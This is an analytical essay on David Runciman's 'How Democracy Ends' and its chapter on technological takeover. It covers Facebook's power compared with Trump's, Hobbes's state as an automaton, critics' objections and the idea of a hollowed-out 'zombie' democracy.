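# David Runciman's How Democracy Ends (2018) on technological takeover

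## The book and the question its technology chapter asks

*How Democracy Ends* (2018) is a book by the British political theorist David Runciman about how a long-established democracy might fail. Its third chapter, "Technological takeover!", considers the possibility that people hand their decisions to machines, and to the companies that own them, while elections carry on as before. Runciman later expanded the argument in *The Handover* (2023), a book about states, corporations and AI.

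Runciman taught politics at Cambridge until 2024 and headed its politics department from 2014 to 2018, while he was working out the argument of *How Democracy Ends*. His first book, published in 1997, was about the personality of the state, the idea that a state is an agent in its own right. His subjects include the history of democracy, theories of the state and of representation, and the role of technology in democratic politics, according to the University of Cambridge's page *Professor David Runciman*.

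The book opens on 20 January 2017, with Runciman and a hall full of international students watching Donald Trump's inauguration on a screen in Cambridge, and closes with an epilogue dated 20 January 2053. In between are three chapters on ways democracy could end and a fourth on what might replace it. "Coup!" is about whether an armed takeover is still realistic, and whether anyone could subvert a democracy without one. "Catastrophe!" covers nuclear war, climate change, bioterrorism and killer robots, any of which could destroy much more than democratic politics. "Technological takeover!" deals with something much less dramatic, since the previous chapter has already covered killer robots. "Something better?" reviews the alternatives, from twenty-first-century authoritarianism to twenty-first-century anarchism.

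### Failing while intact

The book's title began as a question in Runciman's essay *Is this how democracy ends?*, which appeared in the London Review of Books of 1 December 2016, three weeks after Trump's election. Runciman answered that people were looking for the wrong signs. He thought Western countries no longer knew what political failure looked like. He expected "fake disruption followed by institutional paralysis", in which politicians and officials would concentrate on keeping the tanks off the streets and the cash machines open while long-term problems kept piling up. Runciman told Andy Fitch, in an interview about the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, that his first thought on the election had been that this is *not* how democracy ends.

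In the preface, Runciman criticizes political scientists for mostly studying how democracy gets started in places where it is fragile. Democracy there depends on the rich trusting that the poor will not take their money, and on soldiers trusting that civilians will not take their guns. When that trust goes, the country slides back to where it was before, which political scientists call "backsliding". Runciman is interested in the opposite case, a country where people have trusted their institutions for so long that they might not notice when those institutions stop working. Elections, legislatures, courts and newspapers could all follow their procedures and still not deliver what people need from them. "Democracy could fail while remaining intact," he writes, calling the result a hollowed-out version of democracy.

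Runciman thinks voters are complacent about democracy, though he grants that many dislike and distrust their representatives more than ever. He says this distrust leads people to despair rather than to take up arms against the system. His evidence, in the London Review essay, is that many people who said a Trump presidency alarmed them voted for Trump anyway. He reasons that they must have believed American institutions would protect them from him. He made the same point about Brexit, and again in an interview that accompanied an extract from the book in The Economist's *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*, where he argued that an unthinking faith that democracy can survive anything gives voters licence to treat it carelessly. But he infers this faith from how people voted, and there are other explanations. A voter could have been alarmed by Trump but more alarmed by Hillary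 Clinton, which requires no faith in institutions.

### The minimal definition

To judge when a democracy has ended, Runciman starts from a minimal definition, under which a country is a democracy if the losers of an election accept that they have lost and hand over power without violence. He calls this "civil war without the fighting". A country that does it once has the makings of a democracy, and one that does it twice has a democracy that should last. By his count, the losers of American presidential elections had accepted the result fifty-seven times, and power had passed peacefully from one party to the other twenty-one times. The one failure came in 1861, when a group of Southern states refused to accept Abraham Lincoln as president and fought a four-year war over it.

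Runciman's second way of putting it is that the people with guns don't use them. He mainly means the politicians who command the armed forces and the generals under them. Private citizens with rifles matter less, because a functioning state can always outgun them. So the people who could have ended American democracy on inauguration day were sitting beside Trump, and they did nothing. Clinton had won 2.9 million more votes than Trump. Barack Obama had phoned her on election night to insist that she concede quickly.

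Runciman sketches two other ways the election might have gone. Had Trump won and the outgoing president and the military refused to recognise it, the country would have been on the road to civil war. Had Clinton won and Trump refused to accept it, the outcome would have depended on how much violence his supporters were willing to inflict and to suffer, and Runciman's guess was that they would not have kept it up for long. (Trump did refuse to accept defeat after the next election, in 2020.)

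This definition is awkward for the book's thesis because a hollowed-out democracy still meets it. A country that had let machines and their owners take over most of its decisions would also meet it, as long as defeated candidates kept conceding and the army stayed in barracks. Judging that country a failure requires a fuller standard, and the preface contains one. Runciman writes there that modern democracy appeals to people because it brings a society long-term benefits and gives each citizen a voice. He fears that the two will separate, with each still functioning but the combination no longer working. When Fitch asked whether "fail" would have suited the title better than "end", Runciman agreed that it fitted the slow processes he was describing. The technology chapter depends on this fuller standard much more than the chapter on coups does, and people can reasonably disagree about it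 because it can't be checked by observing whether losers concede.

### Why the 1930s are the wrong model

After Trump's election, many writers drew comparisons with the fall of the Weimar Republic. Runciman thinks this misdirects people's attention, because Western societies are now "too affluent, too elderly, too networked" to repeat the 1930s and remember too well what went wrong. The 2016 essay explains why this holds for the United States. Civil disorder tends to break out where the median age is in the low twenties, and the American median is close to forty. The country is far richer than the states where democracy has collapsed before, although its wealth is unequally distributed. Its young people spend much longer in education. Its level of violence is high compared with present-day Europe but low by any historical measure.

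These are good reasons to doubt that Americans will fight one another in large numbers. They are weaker reasons to doubt that an elected leader will keep the elections but weaken everything around them, since this doesn't require young men in the streets. Fitch mentioned this threat in passing, using the political scientists' term "executive aggrandizement". Runciman does limit his claim. He says in the preface that American democracy may survive Trump, but that this wouldn't mean Turkish democracy will survive Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and he expects democracies in different parts of the world to develop differently.

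Runciman compares the state of Western democracy to a mid-life crisis rather than to the 1930s. In his analogy, Trump is the motorbike that a miserable middle-aged man buys on impulse. It could end in a fireball, but more probably the bike ends up parked in the street and the man stays miserable. The Cato Institute's review, *How Democracy Ends*, found the biological comparison overworked, but Runciman uses it to explain how exhaustion and anger can occur together, and why people find it so hard to leave or change a system that has served them well.

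### Machines and their owners

In the preface, Runciman names three differences between the present crisis and those of democracy's youth. Political violence has moved to the fringes. The prospect of disaster, which once spurred people to act, now tends to paralyse them. And the information technology revolution has left democracies dependent on ways of communicating that their citizens "neither control nor fully understand". The three main chapters cover these in order.

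On technological takeover, Runciman wrote in 2018 that intelligent robots were "still some way off", but that low-level, semi-intelligent machines had already arrived, mining data for people and quietly taking the decisions they were too busy to take themselves. These machines promised more efficiency than anything before them, and they belonged to corporations "less accountable than any in modern political history". The chapter's question, which Runciman poses in the preface, is whether people will abdicate democratic responsibility to these new forces "without even saying goodbye".

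The important word is "abdicate". The people give their power away rather than having it seized against their will, as in a coup. They do this a little at a time, because each small surrender saves them trouble, so there is never a day on which anyone could say that democracy had ended.

Runciman does not argue for this large claim about accountability in the preface. He came closer to giving a reason in the interview with The Economist, where he said that Facebook had been good for democracy because the network was broad and open, but also bad for it because the owners ran it secretively. It was a community of two billion people and also the "personal plaything" of one unaccountable man in his thirties, Mark Zuckerberg, who would probably win any contest with the members because he set the rules. Runciman thought only the regulatory power of the state could make Facebook safe for democracy.

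Reviewers differ somewhat on how likely Runciman thinks a technological takeover is. The Cato Institute reviewer understood him to consider it more likely than an environmental or nuclear catastrophe, while the New Statesman reviewer stressed that none of the book's three endings is inevitable.

### Earlier work on the internet and the state

Runciman had been considering this question for several years. *Politics or technology* (2014), an essay he published in The Guardian that May, called the information technology revolution the most significant of the century so far and contrasted it with an American political system that had hardly changed. He returned to the contrast four years later, telling Fitch that a visitor from the late 1980s would find almost everything different today except the way people do politics.

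Runciman put the problem to his own discipline on 24 February 2015, in his inaugural lecture as a Cambridge professor, *Political Theory and Real Politics in the Age of the Internet*. Cambridge has a reputation for "realism" in political theory, which starts from how politics works rather than how it ideally should. Different realists study power, legitimacy or chance. Runciman asked whether any of them could make sense of politics once so much of it had moved online. The abstract includes the question "Do we even know what makes politics real any more?" An article of the same title appeared in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2016.

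*Digital Politics* (Runciman, 2015) turned to the technology companies that summer, in a discussion of why the Labour Party had just lost a British general election. Runciman thought Labour had spent too long on how to campaign with new technology and too little on what the technology was doing to people's lives. He pointed out that users pay for free services with their personal data, which middlemen turn into cash. Google and Facebook set the terms of this market and change them whenever they adjust an algorithm, while national governments trail behind. He was unsure whether governments, or even the European Union, had the power or the expertise to break such companies up. He also noted that his local supermarket had twenty self-service tills and two employees to mind them. Even so, he called it absurd to conclude that the state no longer had much of a role.

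*New Times* is the fullest of these early statements. Runciman wrote it for a New Statesman collection on the future of the left and published it on 22 September 2016. He begins by saying that left-wing parties exist to use the power of the state against unjust distributions of power in society. The digital revolution has made that harder by strengthening two rivals of the state.

Individuals now have access to information, means of communication and outlets for their opinions that nobody had before. Runciman describes this as power exercised as choice. It makes citizens harder to satisfy, because someone used to managing every detail of life from a screen finds government slow and unresponsive, however hard it tries.

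The other is the network. Digital technology has created global networks, and a few of them, including Facebook, are close to being monopolies. People join the network that others have already joined, "because that's where the action is", so a few networks end up with a great deal of power. Runciman says states have no idea how to control them. He puts international finance in the same class, since money is now a form of information and has too many ways to flow.

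The two effects reinforce each other, although the essay does not dwell on this. Each person who freely chooses the network their friends use makes it harder for the next person to choose another. The essay argues from general observation and offers no figures. Its weakest step may be grouping Facebook with finance, which was escaping the control of national governments well before social media existed.

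Runciman did not think the left could get round the problem by becoming a network. He argued that online activists can express their own preferences but cannot change those of people who disagree, and that for this a party has to win power. He thought the state should protect people from the machines' endless demand for information rather than imitate Google, and use what power it still has to make work tolerable and education meaningful. He ended by preferring "an ugly, artificial politics" to an ugly, artificial world. This preference makes more sense alongside the book's third chapter, which returns to Thomas Hobbes's picture of the state as an automaton. The essay treats networks as an outside pressure on the state, whereas by 2018 he was asking whether citizens might give up their democracy themselves.

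The proofs of the book's preface are stamped 13 February 2018, about a month before the main newspaper reports on Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that consulted for Trump's 2016 campaign. According to The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in 'deceptive practices' with Facebook data mining*, the firm had profiled voters with personal information taken from some 50 million Facebook accounts without the owners' consent. The FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, found that the firm had obtained the data by deception, and Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over its own handling of users' privacy.

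It is less clear how much the firm achieved with the data. Britain's information commissioner concluded in 2020 that it had played no significant part in the Brexit referendum, as Research Live reported in *Cambridge Analytica 'not involved' in EU referendum, finds ICO*. Runciman's complaint did not depend on the answer, because his preface, already in proof, was about the power the technology companies had when everything was working normally, not about an outside firm taking data by deceit. But the book came out during the row, and in May Prospect ran its piece on it as *Why Mark Zuckerberg is a bigger threat to democracy than Donald Trump* (2018).

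## States and companies as machines, and why Zuckerberg worried Runciman more than Trump

Runciman's comparison of Zuckerberg and Trump rests on an argument about machines. In the extract from the third chapter that The Economist printed, he writes that people have long lived among immensely powerful, unthinking machines, by which he means states, political parties, bureaucracies and companies. He thinks that how to live with them has always been the central question of modern politics.

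In Runciman's account, Mohandas Gandhi, the leader of India's independence movement, thought that the political machine dominated Western democracy and wanted to be rid of such machines. The German sociologist Max Weber agreed with the description but thought little could be done about it. Weber called parties "machines" because they were soulless constructions, designed to withstand the daily grind of winning and holding power, and he called bureaucracy an "iron cage". He could not imagine a modern society working without parties or bureaucracy. Runciman sides with him and calls Gandhi's hope utopian. Democracy therefore alienates people in a peculiar way, since the organisations that give citizens a voice also make them cogs.

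Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and reformer who wrote a century before Weber, wanted politics to be more mechanical. His critics mocked him as a "calculating machine" because he seemed to be looking for a formula for human happiness. Runciman defends him on the grounds that he wanted politics to be less cruel, less arbitrary and more tolerant of human difference, and thought that making it more formulaic would free it from prejudice. An official who has to apply the same rule to everyone has less room to punish the people he dislikes. In Runciman's summary, "to humanise politics you had to be willing to dehumanise it first". Because Runciman accepts this, he has to show that Facebook is the wrong kind of machine, or that the wrong people control it, rather than object to it merely for being a machine.

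### Hobbes's robot

The oldest machine in the chapter is the state as Thomas Hobbes described it in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes called it an automaton, meaning a thing that moves by artificial means, and Runciman reads the word as "robot". This robot has only the thoughts that its human parts give it. If its structure is right, it turns what people want and fear into rational decisions, and stops those wants and fears from feeding violent mistrust. People who distrust their neighbours have a reason to strike first, but they lose that reason once a power above them all would crush whoever attacked.

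Hobbes's state has to be frightening enough that no individual would take it on, but reassuring because people built it for their own benefit. Runciman describes it as a robot with a human face. It must look human because its job is to control human beings, and it must work like a machine because Hobbes concluded from the ancient world that politics conducted directly between people ends in a violent free-for-all. All the ancient states fell apart, but Hobbes thought an artificial one could last.

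Runciman sees two risks in building a state as a machine. It might be too weak, because other artificial creatures might be more ruthless, more efficient and less human. Or it could "go native" in a world of machines and become entirely artificial, like the things it was supposed to regulate. Runciman calls this the original fear of the modern age, that people will become too much like machines. Guarding against both risks at once is hard, because a state that copies its rivals' efficiency to keep up also becomes more like them. This may be why Runciman advised the left in 2016 not to make the state imitate Google.

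### Companies as robots

Runciman says corporations were the machines that frightened Hobbes most. There is some support for this in *Leviathan*. In the chapter on what weakens and dissolves a state, Hobbes compares a great number of corporations to worms in a man's entrails. But much more of the chapter is about divided authority and seditious opinions, so "most" is probably an exaggeration. This doesn't undermine Runciman's argument, which depends on companies resembling robots.

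Runciman describes a corporation as an unnatural assemblage of human beings that people have brought to artificial life to serve them, with the danger that they may end up serving it. It has no conscience because it has no soul, and it can outlive everyone in it. Allianz, Daimler, Deutsche Bank and Siemens were all founded in the nineteenth century and are still among Germany's biggest companies, even though German society came close to destroying itself in the first half of the twentieth, as though, Runciman says, human madness had nothing to do with them.

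Most companies have short lives, and people create them and wind them up with little thought. Some are shells inside other shells, set up to make it hard for ordinary people to understand what the parent company is doing. One fear about intelligent robots is that they might copy themselves, and Runciman thinks the corporate world already gives some idea of what that would be like.

The comparison between companies and robots is weakest on copying. Shell companies exist because people have lawyers register them, and people could stop doing so, whereas a self-copying robot would need no instructions. The comparison works better for conscience and lifespan. A company can do serious harm even when each employee's part in it is small and defensible, and the company can keep operating after all of those employees have retired.

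All of this is also true of states, which are artificial agents without souls and sometimes last for centuries. Runciman's preference for the state therefore rests on democracy. He thinks that a state controlled by its citizens can humanise the artificial modern world, and that democratic politics had largely done so until now.

### The East India Company and Standard Oil

Runciman writes that before the eighteenth century, states and corporations competed for territory and influence, and nobody could be sure that the states would win. The East India Company fought wars, raised taxes and outmatched the state in many parts of the world. As states grew stronger, and particularly as they became more democratic, they asserted themselves over corporations. His two examples are Britain's nationalisation of the East India Company in 1858 and Roosevelt's break-up of American monopolies at the start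 of the twentieth century.

In 1858 a state did subdue a company, but it was hardly a democratic state. Most British men and all British women still couldn't vote in parliamentary elections. Runciman told Fitch that Britain had representative government well before he would call it a democracy, and the book puts about three hundred years between Hobbes's *Leviathan* and a fully developed modern democracy. Nationalising the company after the Indian rebellion of 1857 also didn't make its power answerable to the people it had ruled, because they couldn't vote out the British government either. Gandhi, who was born in 1869, grew up under British rule.

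The American example is better. The extract gives only the surname, but the date shows that it refers to Theodore Roosevelt, president from 1901 to 1909. Pierre Lemieux, in *Tyranny by Facebook or by Leviathan?*, his review of the book for the Cato Institute, wrongly identifies him as Franklin Roosevelt, who did not take office until 1933. In Theodore's time, the United States had mass elections, although women could not yet vote in most states and the South kept most of its Black citizens from voting.

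Runciman adds that a vast political machine, rather than Roosevelt himself, really broke the monopolies. Roosevelt was its human face, and "This was the Leviathan in action." The case of Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, supports his point. Roosevelt's government sued it in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, two years after he had left office. In a passage that the Cato Institute review quotes, Runciman asks why a democracy that could face down Standard Oil shouldn't take on Google and Facebook.

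He was less confident in interviews. He told Joshua Cohen, the editor of Boston Review, that the monopoly-busting of that era gave grounds for hope, but that reformers then had plenty of room to expand what democracy did, because women couldn't vote, taxes were low and there was hardly any welfare state. That room has mostly gone, and he even wondered whether governing the internet was "fit for democratic control".

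Runciman gave a different reason for doubt in an email interview with Francis Wilkinson for Bloomberg Opinion in May 2018. He said the new monopolies combine so many interests that it is hard to tell where their influence starts and ends. Money and power also move faster than they used to, while democratic politics has come to look cumbersome. He found Congress's recent attempt to question Zuckerberg embarrassing.

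Even if he is right that only the state can make Facebook safe for democracy, the state may still fail to do it.

### Could Facebook become a Leviathan?

Banks and oil companies have long been used to complaints about their wealth and power. Runciman thinks the technology companies that have overtaken them (Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple) are different because they are young, believe that what they do is good and are not used to being loathed. Facebook also has an unusual combination of powers. Runciman told Wilkinson, repeating a line from the book, that being Zuckerberg is like being "Rockefeller and Hearst combined", since Zuckerberg owns both the digital oil wells and the digital printing presses. (William Randolph Hearst was the great American newspaper owner of Rockefeller's time.) This matters for the Standard Oil precedent because a company that supplies much of the public's news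 can influence the voters and politicians who might want to break it up.

Almost anyone could join Facebook, but hardly anyone had a say in running it, and being a user carries no vote. The company's annual filing, quoted in ZNetwork's *Mark Zuckerberg's dilemma*, says its founder can exercise a majority of the voting power. He can do this without owning most of the company because it has two classes of share. He held about 61% of the votes in August 2026, according to *The Man Who Cannot Be Overruled Wants to Talk About Balance of Power* (2026).

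Runciman worries less about one man's absolute power than about a network that works like a state. The divine authority of ancient rulers turned out to be an illusion, he writes, and "A pharaoh is no match for the machine-like efficiency of the modern state." Even twenty-first-century emperors have weaknesses. "The real threat," he continues, "comes if Facebook is able to mimic the Leviathan." Hobbes's state draws its strength from the people who make it up and is stronger than any of them. A network of two billion people could come to resemble that, particularly if its members began to get from it what they used to get from their country. According to Lemieux, the book says that social networks offer a sense of belonging that substitutes for the state.

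A few weeks before the book came out, Henry Farrell, Margaret Levi and Tim O'Reilly (2018) made a similar comparison in a Vox article, *Mark Zuckerberg Runs a Nation-state, and He's the King*. They started from Zuckerberg's remark that in many ways Facebook is more like a government than a traditional company. Facebook could ruin the business models of companies that depended on it, and could change how its users related to one another without their realising. Farrell and colleagues also used the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that computer code is law, because software sets the rules for what its users can do. On this view, Facebook was a sovereign and Zuckerberg its chief lawgiver.

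They also said the comparison fails in two ways, because Facebook cannot tax anyone or use physical violence to make people obey. For Hobbes this would be a very large gap, since people obey his state partly out of fear. The East India Company had both powers, so by that standard Facebook in 2018 was much further from being a Leviathan than the company had been two centuries earlier. Facebook would have to get obedience from people's dependence on it instead.

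Farrell and colleagues and Runciman all see one-man rule as a weakness, but they would address it differently. According to The Week's *The madness of King Zuck*, the Vox article argued that kings struggle to win broad trust because nobody can check them, and that replacing a bad king with a better one doesn't solve this. The Vox article counted Facebook's decision to let a committee of academics study its effects as a real concession, but The Week pointed out that Facebook could withdraw such concessions whenever they became inconvenient. H2O's *Internet & Society* (2019), a university course reader, notes that the Vox article suggested powerful platform managers should "tie their own hands" for the public's sake.

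A ruler who gives up the ability to break a promise is easier to believe, but someone with a majority of the votes can generally take that ability back. The exception is when a court will hold him to the promise, and then he is still relying on the state to bind him. Runciman told Fitch that people can't just keep asking the platforms to fix themselves. According to The Week, real democracy on Facebook would require user ownership, nationalisation or a breakup. Runciman's two precedents cover the last two, since Britain nationalised the East India Company and the United States broke up Standard Oil.

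### The ranking of Zuckerberg above Trump

In a line from the book that Prospect quotes, Runciman calls Zuckerberg "a bigger threat to American democracy than Donald Trump". One reason is that he rates the threat from Trump low. In the preface he expects something relatively routine to come after Trump, and near the end, in a passage that the New Statesman review quotes, he predicts that the United States will still be inaugurating elected presidents in 2053. Another reason is his argument that states and companies are machines. Trump was the temporary head of a machine that Americans had spent two centuries learning to restrain, while Zuckerberg controlled a new one that the state didn't yet know how to deal with.

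Runciman compared the two men more directly in a January interview with the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, before the book appeared (Schwartz, 2018). Asked why Zuckerberg was the greater danger, he answered that everyone could see what Trump was doing. He thought Zuckerberg was a decent man who meant democracy no harm, but who had vast and unprecedented forms of power and ran a remarkably secretive organisation. Runciman said the danger was our ignorance, because nobody knew what effect Facebook was having on elections, news or political parties.

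As it stands, this isn't a good reason to rank Zuckerberg above Trump. If nobody knows how much harm Facebook is doing, it could be doing very little. The secrecy does show that people would be slow to react if the harm were large, which fits the book's general worry about failures that nobody notices, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

After the book was published, Runciman explained more fully why Zuckerberg worried him more than Trump, in an interview in Chicago with Danielle Charette and Jacob Hamburger for the web magazine Tocqueville 21. He said Trump could see the barriers around him as clearly as his opponents could. Those barriers might break, but people knew what restraining him would involve. Zuckerberg's shareholders weren't holding him to account, and he had no equivalent of the State of the Union address, where everyone in the room understands what is going on.

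Runciman was sure that Trump was more malevolent than Zuckerberg, but he was more frightened by people who don't understand their power than by people who do. Zuckerberg seemed surprised to learn what people were using Facebook for, and still believed his good intentions would make it all right. Runciman also pointed out that the "nasty old man" in the White House would be gone relatively soon. When Charette remarked that Zuckerberg was relatively young, Runciman joked that Zuckerberg might live forever.

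Trump refused to accept defeat in 2020 and returned to office in January 2025, so he was less well contained and less temporary than Runciman supposed. Runciman's ranking of Zuckerberg as the greater threat also depends on how one defines democracy. Under the minimal definition, a president who won't concede is a far more direct threat than the owner of a social network. The ranking makes sense only under the fuller definition, because a company could undermine democracy in that sense without disrupting any transfer of power.

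### Lemieux's objection

Lemieux thinks Runciman is wrong to fear companies like Facebook more than the state. A person can leave Facebook far more easily than "close one's account with the state", and Lemieux remarks that many people would like to change countries as easily as they switch from Amazon to Walmart. Only the state has prisons, and he says the power of advertising is nothing compared with them. Information about people becomes dangerous when a state can use it to coerce them. Private interests may capture the state, but the power they gain is still the state's power to coerce. Lemieux would therefore limit that power severely, whereas Runciman would use more of it.

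Lemieux also doubts that the machine works as Runciman describes. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, which economists call rational ignorance. Organised interests do have a reason to study them, and they bend policy in their favour. Lemieux also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. This makes it unclear what it would mean for a state to turn its citizens' wishes into a rational outcome. Lemieux complains that Runciman uses the word "we" as if this problem didn't exist.

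Runciman replies that people who leave Facebook lose a network all their friends use and still live under a government that its remaining users help to elect. Although users can leave Facebook more easily than citizens can leave a state, they can't vote out Zuckerberg as citizens can vote out the people who run a state.

Runciman's best reply on prisons is the East India Company, which had soldiers and collected taxes. Nothing about companies as such keeps them from coercing people. They mostly don't do it now because states took that power away. If states became as weak as Lemieux would like, companies might get some of it back. Lemieux could reply that he wants a limited state, not a feeble one, and that a state can keep private armies illegal without supervising what people read.

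Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect voting method, but this is less of a problem for Runciman than it looks, because a country can decide who governs, and later remove them, without one. The objection about ignorant voters and organised interests is more serious, because it concerns whether the state would regulate Facebook for the public's benefit or for somebody else's. Runciman's plan needs a state that is strong enough to control the technology companies and that citizens still control. His own book argues that citizens may be losing that control without noticing, in which case they would not gain power over Facebook when the state did.

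## Networks, automatic decisions and democracy without substance

Runciman argues that people give up control by letting machines make small decisions for them, turning to networks for what parties and parliaments can't give them, and behaving online like the crowds of ancient democracies. Meanwhile, governments use the same technology to watch them. All of this can happen without a plot, or even a politician who wants democracy to end.

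### Delegating decisions

The data-mining machines in Runciman's preface mostly deal with private and trivial matters. He explained in interviews how the habit of using them might reach politics. He told Wilkinson that pressing problems often demand technical solutions, which are often beyond democratic control, and that the voting public's input was "getting downgraded all the time". People wait for others to provide the answers, which he called undignified, and then turn on the experts.

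He went further with Fitch, suggesting that machines might have to take over some functions of the democratic state. Fitch had picked out the book's description of future leaders as explainers-in-chief, politicians who are good at understanding machines' solutions and explaining them to everyone else. These leaders would still face elections, but voters who removed one would get another explainer and the same decision, because neither politician had made it.

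Democracies already delegate a lot. Many let a central bank set interest rates, and few voters think this ends self-government, because a parliament could take the power back. Delegating to machines is worse if nobody can reverse it, perhaps because a company owns the system or because officials no longer know how to do the job themselves. Runciman gave neither interviewer an example of a government that was unable to reverse such a decision, so in 2018 this was a forecast.

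### Belonging and speed

Runciman uses "network" to mean the connections among people, among machines, and between the two. The network gives its members company and an immediate response, and political parties are bad at providing either. Runciman writes that voters want politicians to be real people, but many politicians "come across as automatons", and that the mechanical quality of party politics has become its curse. Weber thought parties had to be machines, but voters now punish them for being mechanical.

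In *In a Frozen Crouch*, his review for the London Review of Books, the historian Colin Kidd summarises Runciman's argument that party machines also used to sift out extremists and purists, and that the big parties overlapped enough for their members to have something in common. Online echo chambers have replaced these parties. As evidence of the new hostility, Runciman cites a rise in the share of Republicans who didn't want their child to marry a Democrat, from 5% in 1980 to 49% in 2010. (Political scientists usually date the earlier figure to 1960.) The change is striking, but it is little evidence of the effect of networks, since Facebook opened to the general public only in 2006.

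The speed of digital technology makes people impatient with politics. Runciman (2025), in *Democracy in the age of social media*, argues that the technology favours immediacy, so people act on impulse when they could take time to reach a collective response. In the book he compares this with online shopping, where he thinks buyer's remorse is fairly uncommon because "there isn't time for it". Lemieux replied that shoppers return 15–20% of what they buy online. This refutes the example but somewhat strengthens Runciman's argument, because a voter who regrets an election has to wait years for the next one, while a shopper can return a coat within days.

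In *Democracy's Midlife Crisis* (2019), the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who admired the book, explains why Runciman thinks the networks' business conflicts with democracy. Democracy keeps the future open and lets people change their minds when they meet different views or new information, whereas the internet companies profit from giving people more of the same. In a line that Prospect quotes, Runciman says people keep checking their phones for news, as long as it "chimes with what we would like to be true".

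### The online crowd

Runciman rejects the comparison of Twitter (now X) with the Wild West. In a passage that Lemieux quotes, he calls it "the closest thing we have to democracy of the ancient world" and describes it as fickle, violent and overpowering. (Kidd's quotation has "empowering" instead of "overpowering".) The majority can no longer kill the offender, but Kidd points out that a single badly phrased message can now expose anyone to public shaming.

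Lemieux adds that social media lack the controls of ancient democracy. Athenian citizens could ostracise at most one man a year, by a formal vote, and he could return after ten years with his property intact. An online crowd has no quorum, and nobody decides when the punishment is over.

The comparison is weaker on power, because the Athenian assembly made laws and declared wars, whereas people on Twitter decide nothing. They can damage democracy only through someone who does have power, such as a politician who is afraid of them.

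### Surveillance and China

Runciman argues that the information age has tended to strengthen authoritarian states, according to one reader's chapter summaries, *Review and notes: How Democracy Ends*, which give China's social credit system as an example. According to Müller, adding the power of algorithms to a state committed to watching all its citizens produces contemporary China, which Runciman regards as a serious rival to democracy. Western accounts at the time often exaggerated the credit system, although the state did have the ability to watch people. China had no single score for every citizen, only local trials and official blacklists, including one of people who had defied court judgments.

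China was not a democracy to begin with, so its example can't show how a democracy gradually disappears. Runciman suggested one way this might happen in Western countries in a talk in October 2018. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had not read the book, described the talk in *How democracy ends: a review and reevaluation* (2018). Ngo asked where the British and Americans would direct their frustration if their economies kept growing slowly. One of Runciman's answers was that Western governments might become more autocratic and put heavy pressure on technology companies, perhaps eventually controlling them.

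This is uncomfortable for Runciman, because he wants the state to regulate Facebook. A government that took charge of Facebook's data to protect citizens from Zuckerberg could use the same data to watch them, which is close to what Lemieux fears.

### Mindlessness and the instant vote

"The threat to democracy is not manipulation," Runciman writes, in a passage that Lemieux quotes. "It is mindlessness." Manipulation requires someone who tricks voters into giving him what he wants. Investigators can find that person, as they found Cambridge Analytica, and regulators can punish him. There is no culprit when people react and vote without stopping to think. The systems they use reward them for reacting, and the systems' owners may be as surprised as anyone by the result.

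Lemieux thinks Runciman misses an obvious cause, voters' rational ignorance, which doesn't depend on phones. Lemieux also quotes Runciman's claim that collective decisions beat individual ones "if our biases are allowed to cancel each other out", and calls this a big "if".

It is, but it also gives Runciman a reply. Suppose a thousand people guess the weight of an ox. If each guesses alone, many of the high and low errors cancel out, and the average may be close. If they all hear the same guess first, they tend to err in the same direction, and asking another thousand people who heard it doesn't help. Ignorant voters do less harm when their mistakes are scattered, and a network that shows people what their friends already think could push those mistakes in the same direction.

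Runciman distrusts online direct democracy for similar reasons. Phones would make it easy for citizens to vote on every question themselves. He calls pure democracy "a terrifying thing" because a crowd can easily turn on anyone who displeases it, and he thinks elected representatives can manage unrealistic or contradictory public demands. Lemieux objects that the same voters elect the representatives. But they elect them for years at a time, which gives voters and representatives a chance to think again.

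The reader's notes mention the death penalty as something the public might bring back. Kidd reports that 75% of the British public favoured its return in 1983 and that support fell below half only in 2015. Politicians never offered a referendum on it, and Kidd thinks the public mood mellowed, though it might have soured. But he also asks whether liberals who thwart the will of the people for decades are themselves a danger to democracy.

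Runciman told Fitch that he wanted experiments with consultation and deliberation as well as referendums. In the talk that Ngo heard, he also reconsidered Plato's argument that direct democracy would mean rule by the poor, the ignorant and the young, who outnumber everyone else. Western populations have become richer, older and better educated, so they look more like their representatives, and direct democracy over the internet might become feasible. Ngo still thought it a bad idea. Older and better educated voters would ease Plato's worry, but they can join an online mob as fast as anyone, and mindlessness depends on how quickly people decide.

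### Zombie democracy

Runciman introduces "zombie democracy" in his argument about coups. Murtaza Hussain quotes the main passages in *Democracy Dies in the Blinding Light of Day*, his review for The Intercept. A coup that hides behind the workings of democracy can rely on the public's "innate passivity", because in most democracies people already spend much of their time watching representatives decide for them. In a zombie democracy they watch a performance, and their role is to give or withhold applause at the appropriate moments. It needs "ever more characterful performers" to keep their attention.

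According to Kidd, Runciman's example is a referendum in which politicians choose the question and then decide what the answer means. Runciman thinks the Brexit referendum gave the British executive more control, since it now had the job of delivering what the people wanted. But Brexit is an awkward example of stage management, because the prime minister who called the referendum campaigned for the losing side and announced his resignation the morning after the vote.

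Technological takeover could produce the same spectacle as a hidden coup without anybody behind it. Hussain quotes Runciman's forecast that elections will go on for decades with plenty of sound and fury, but that "the technology and structures of modern life" will leave voting able to change very little. Runciman calls this a "half-life" democracy. People who comment on social media all day may not look passive, but liking and sharing are a kind of applause, and people can do both constantly without deciding anything.

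Runciman's account reminded Hussain less of George Orwell's *1984* than of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where entertainment keeps people docile. Lemieux also thought of Huxley, and asked why Runciman didn't call such a condition tyranny. Runciman could answer that the word suggests a tyrant, and that people who look for one will miss what is happening.

### How technology might help

Runciman was more hopeful than the word "zombie" suggests. He told The Economist that the digital revolution's effect on politics was still to come, and that "technology could still set us free". He saw politics itself, as always, as the obstacle to improving politics. Hussain also found hope in the book, because local communities might use technology to reorganise themselves and give citizens more to do.

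Ngo reports Runciman saying that people might also "go around their governments" and find areas of life where politics matters less. Ngo's example was young men who work less and spend the time playing video games. Runciman told Fitch that human flourishing might go around politics in this century, but that he was "enough of a conservative" to think it a big risk to leave political decisions behind. People who turn from politics to something they prefer may be freer, but they also stop supervising those who still make political decisions.

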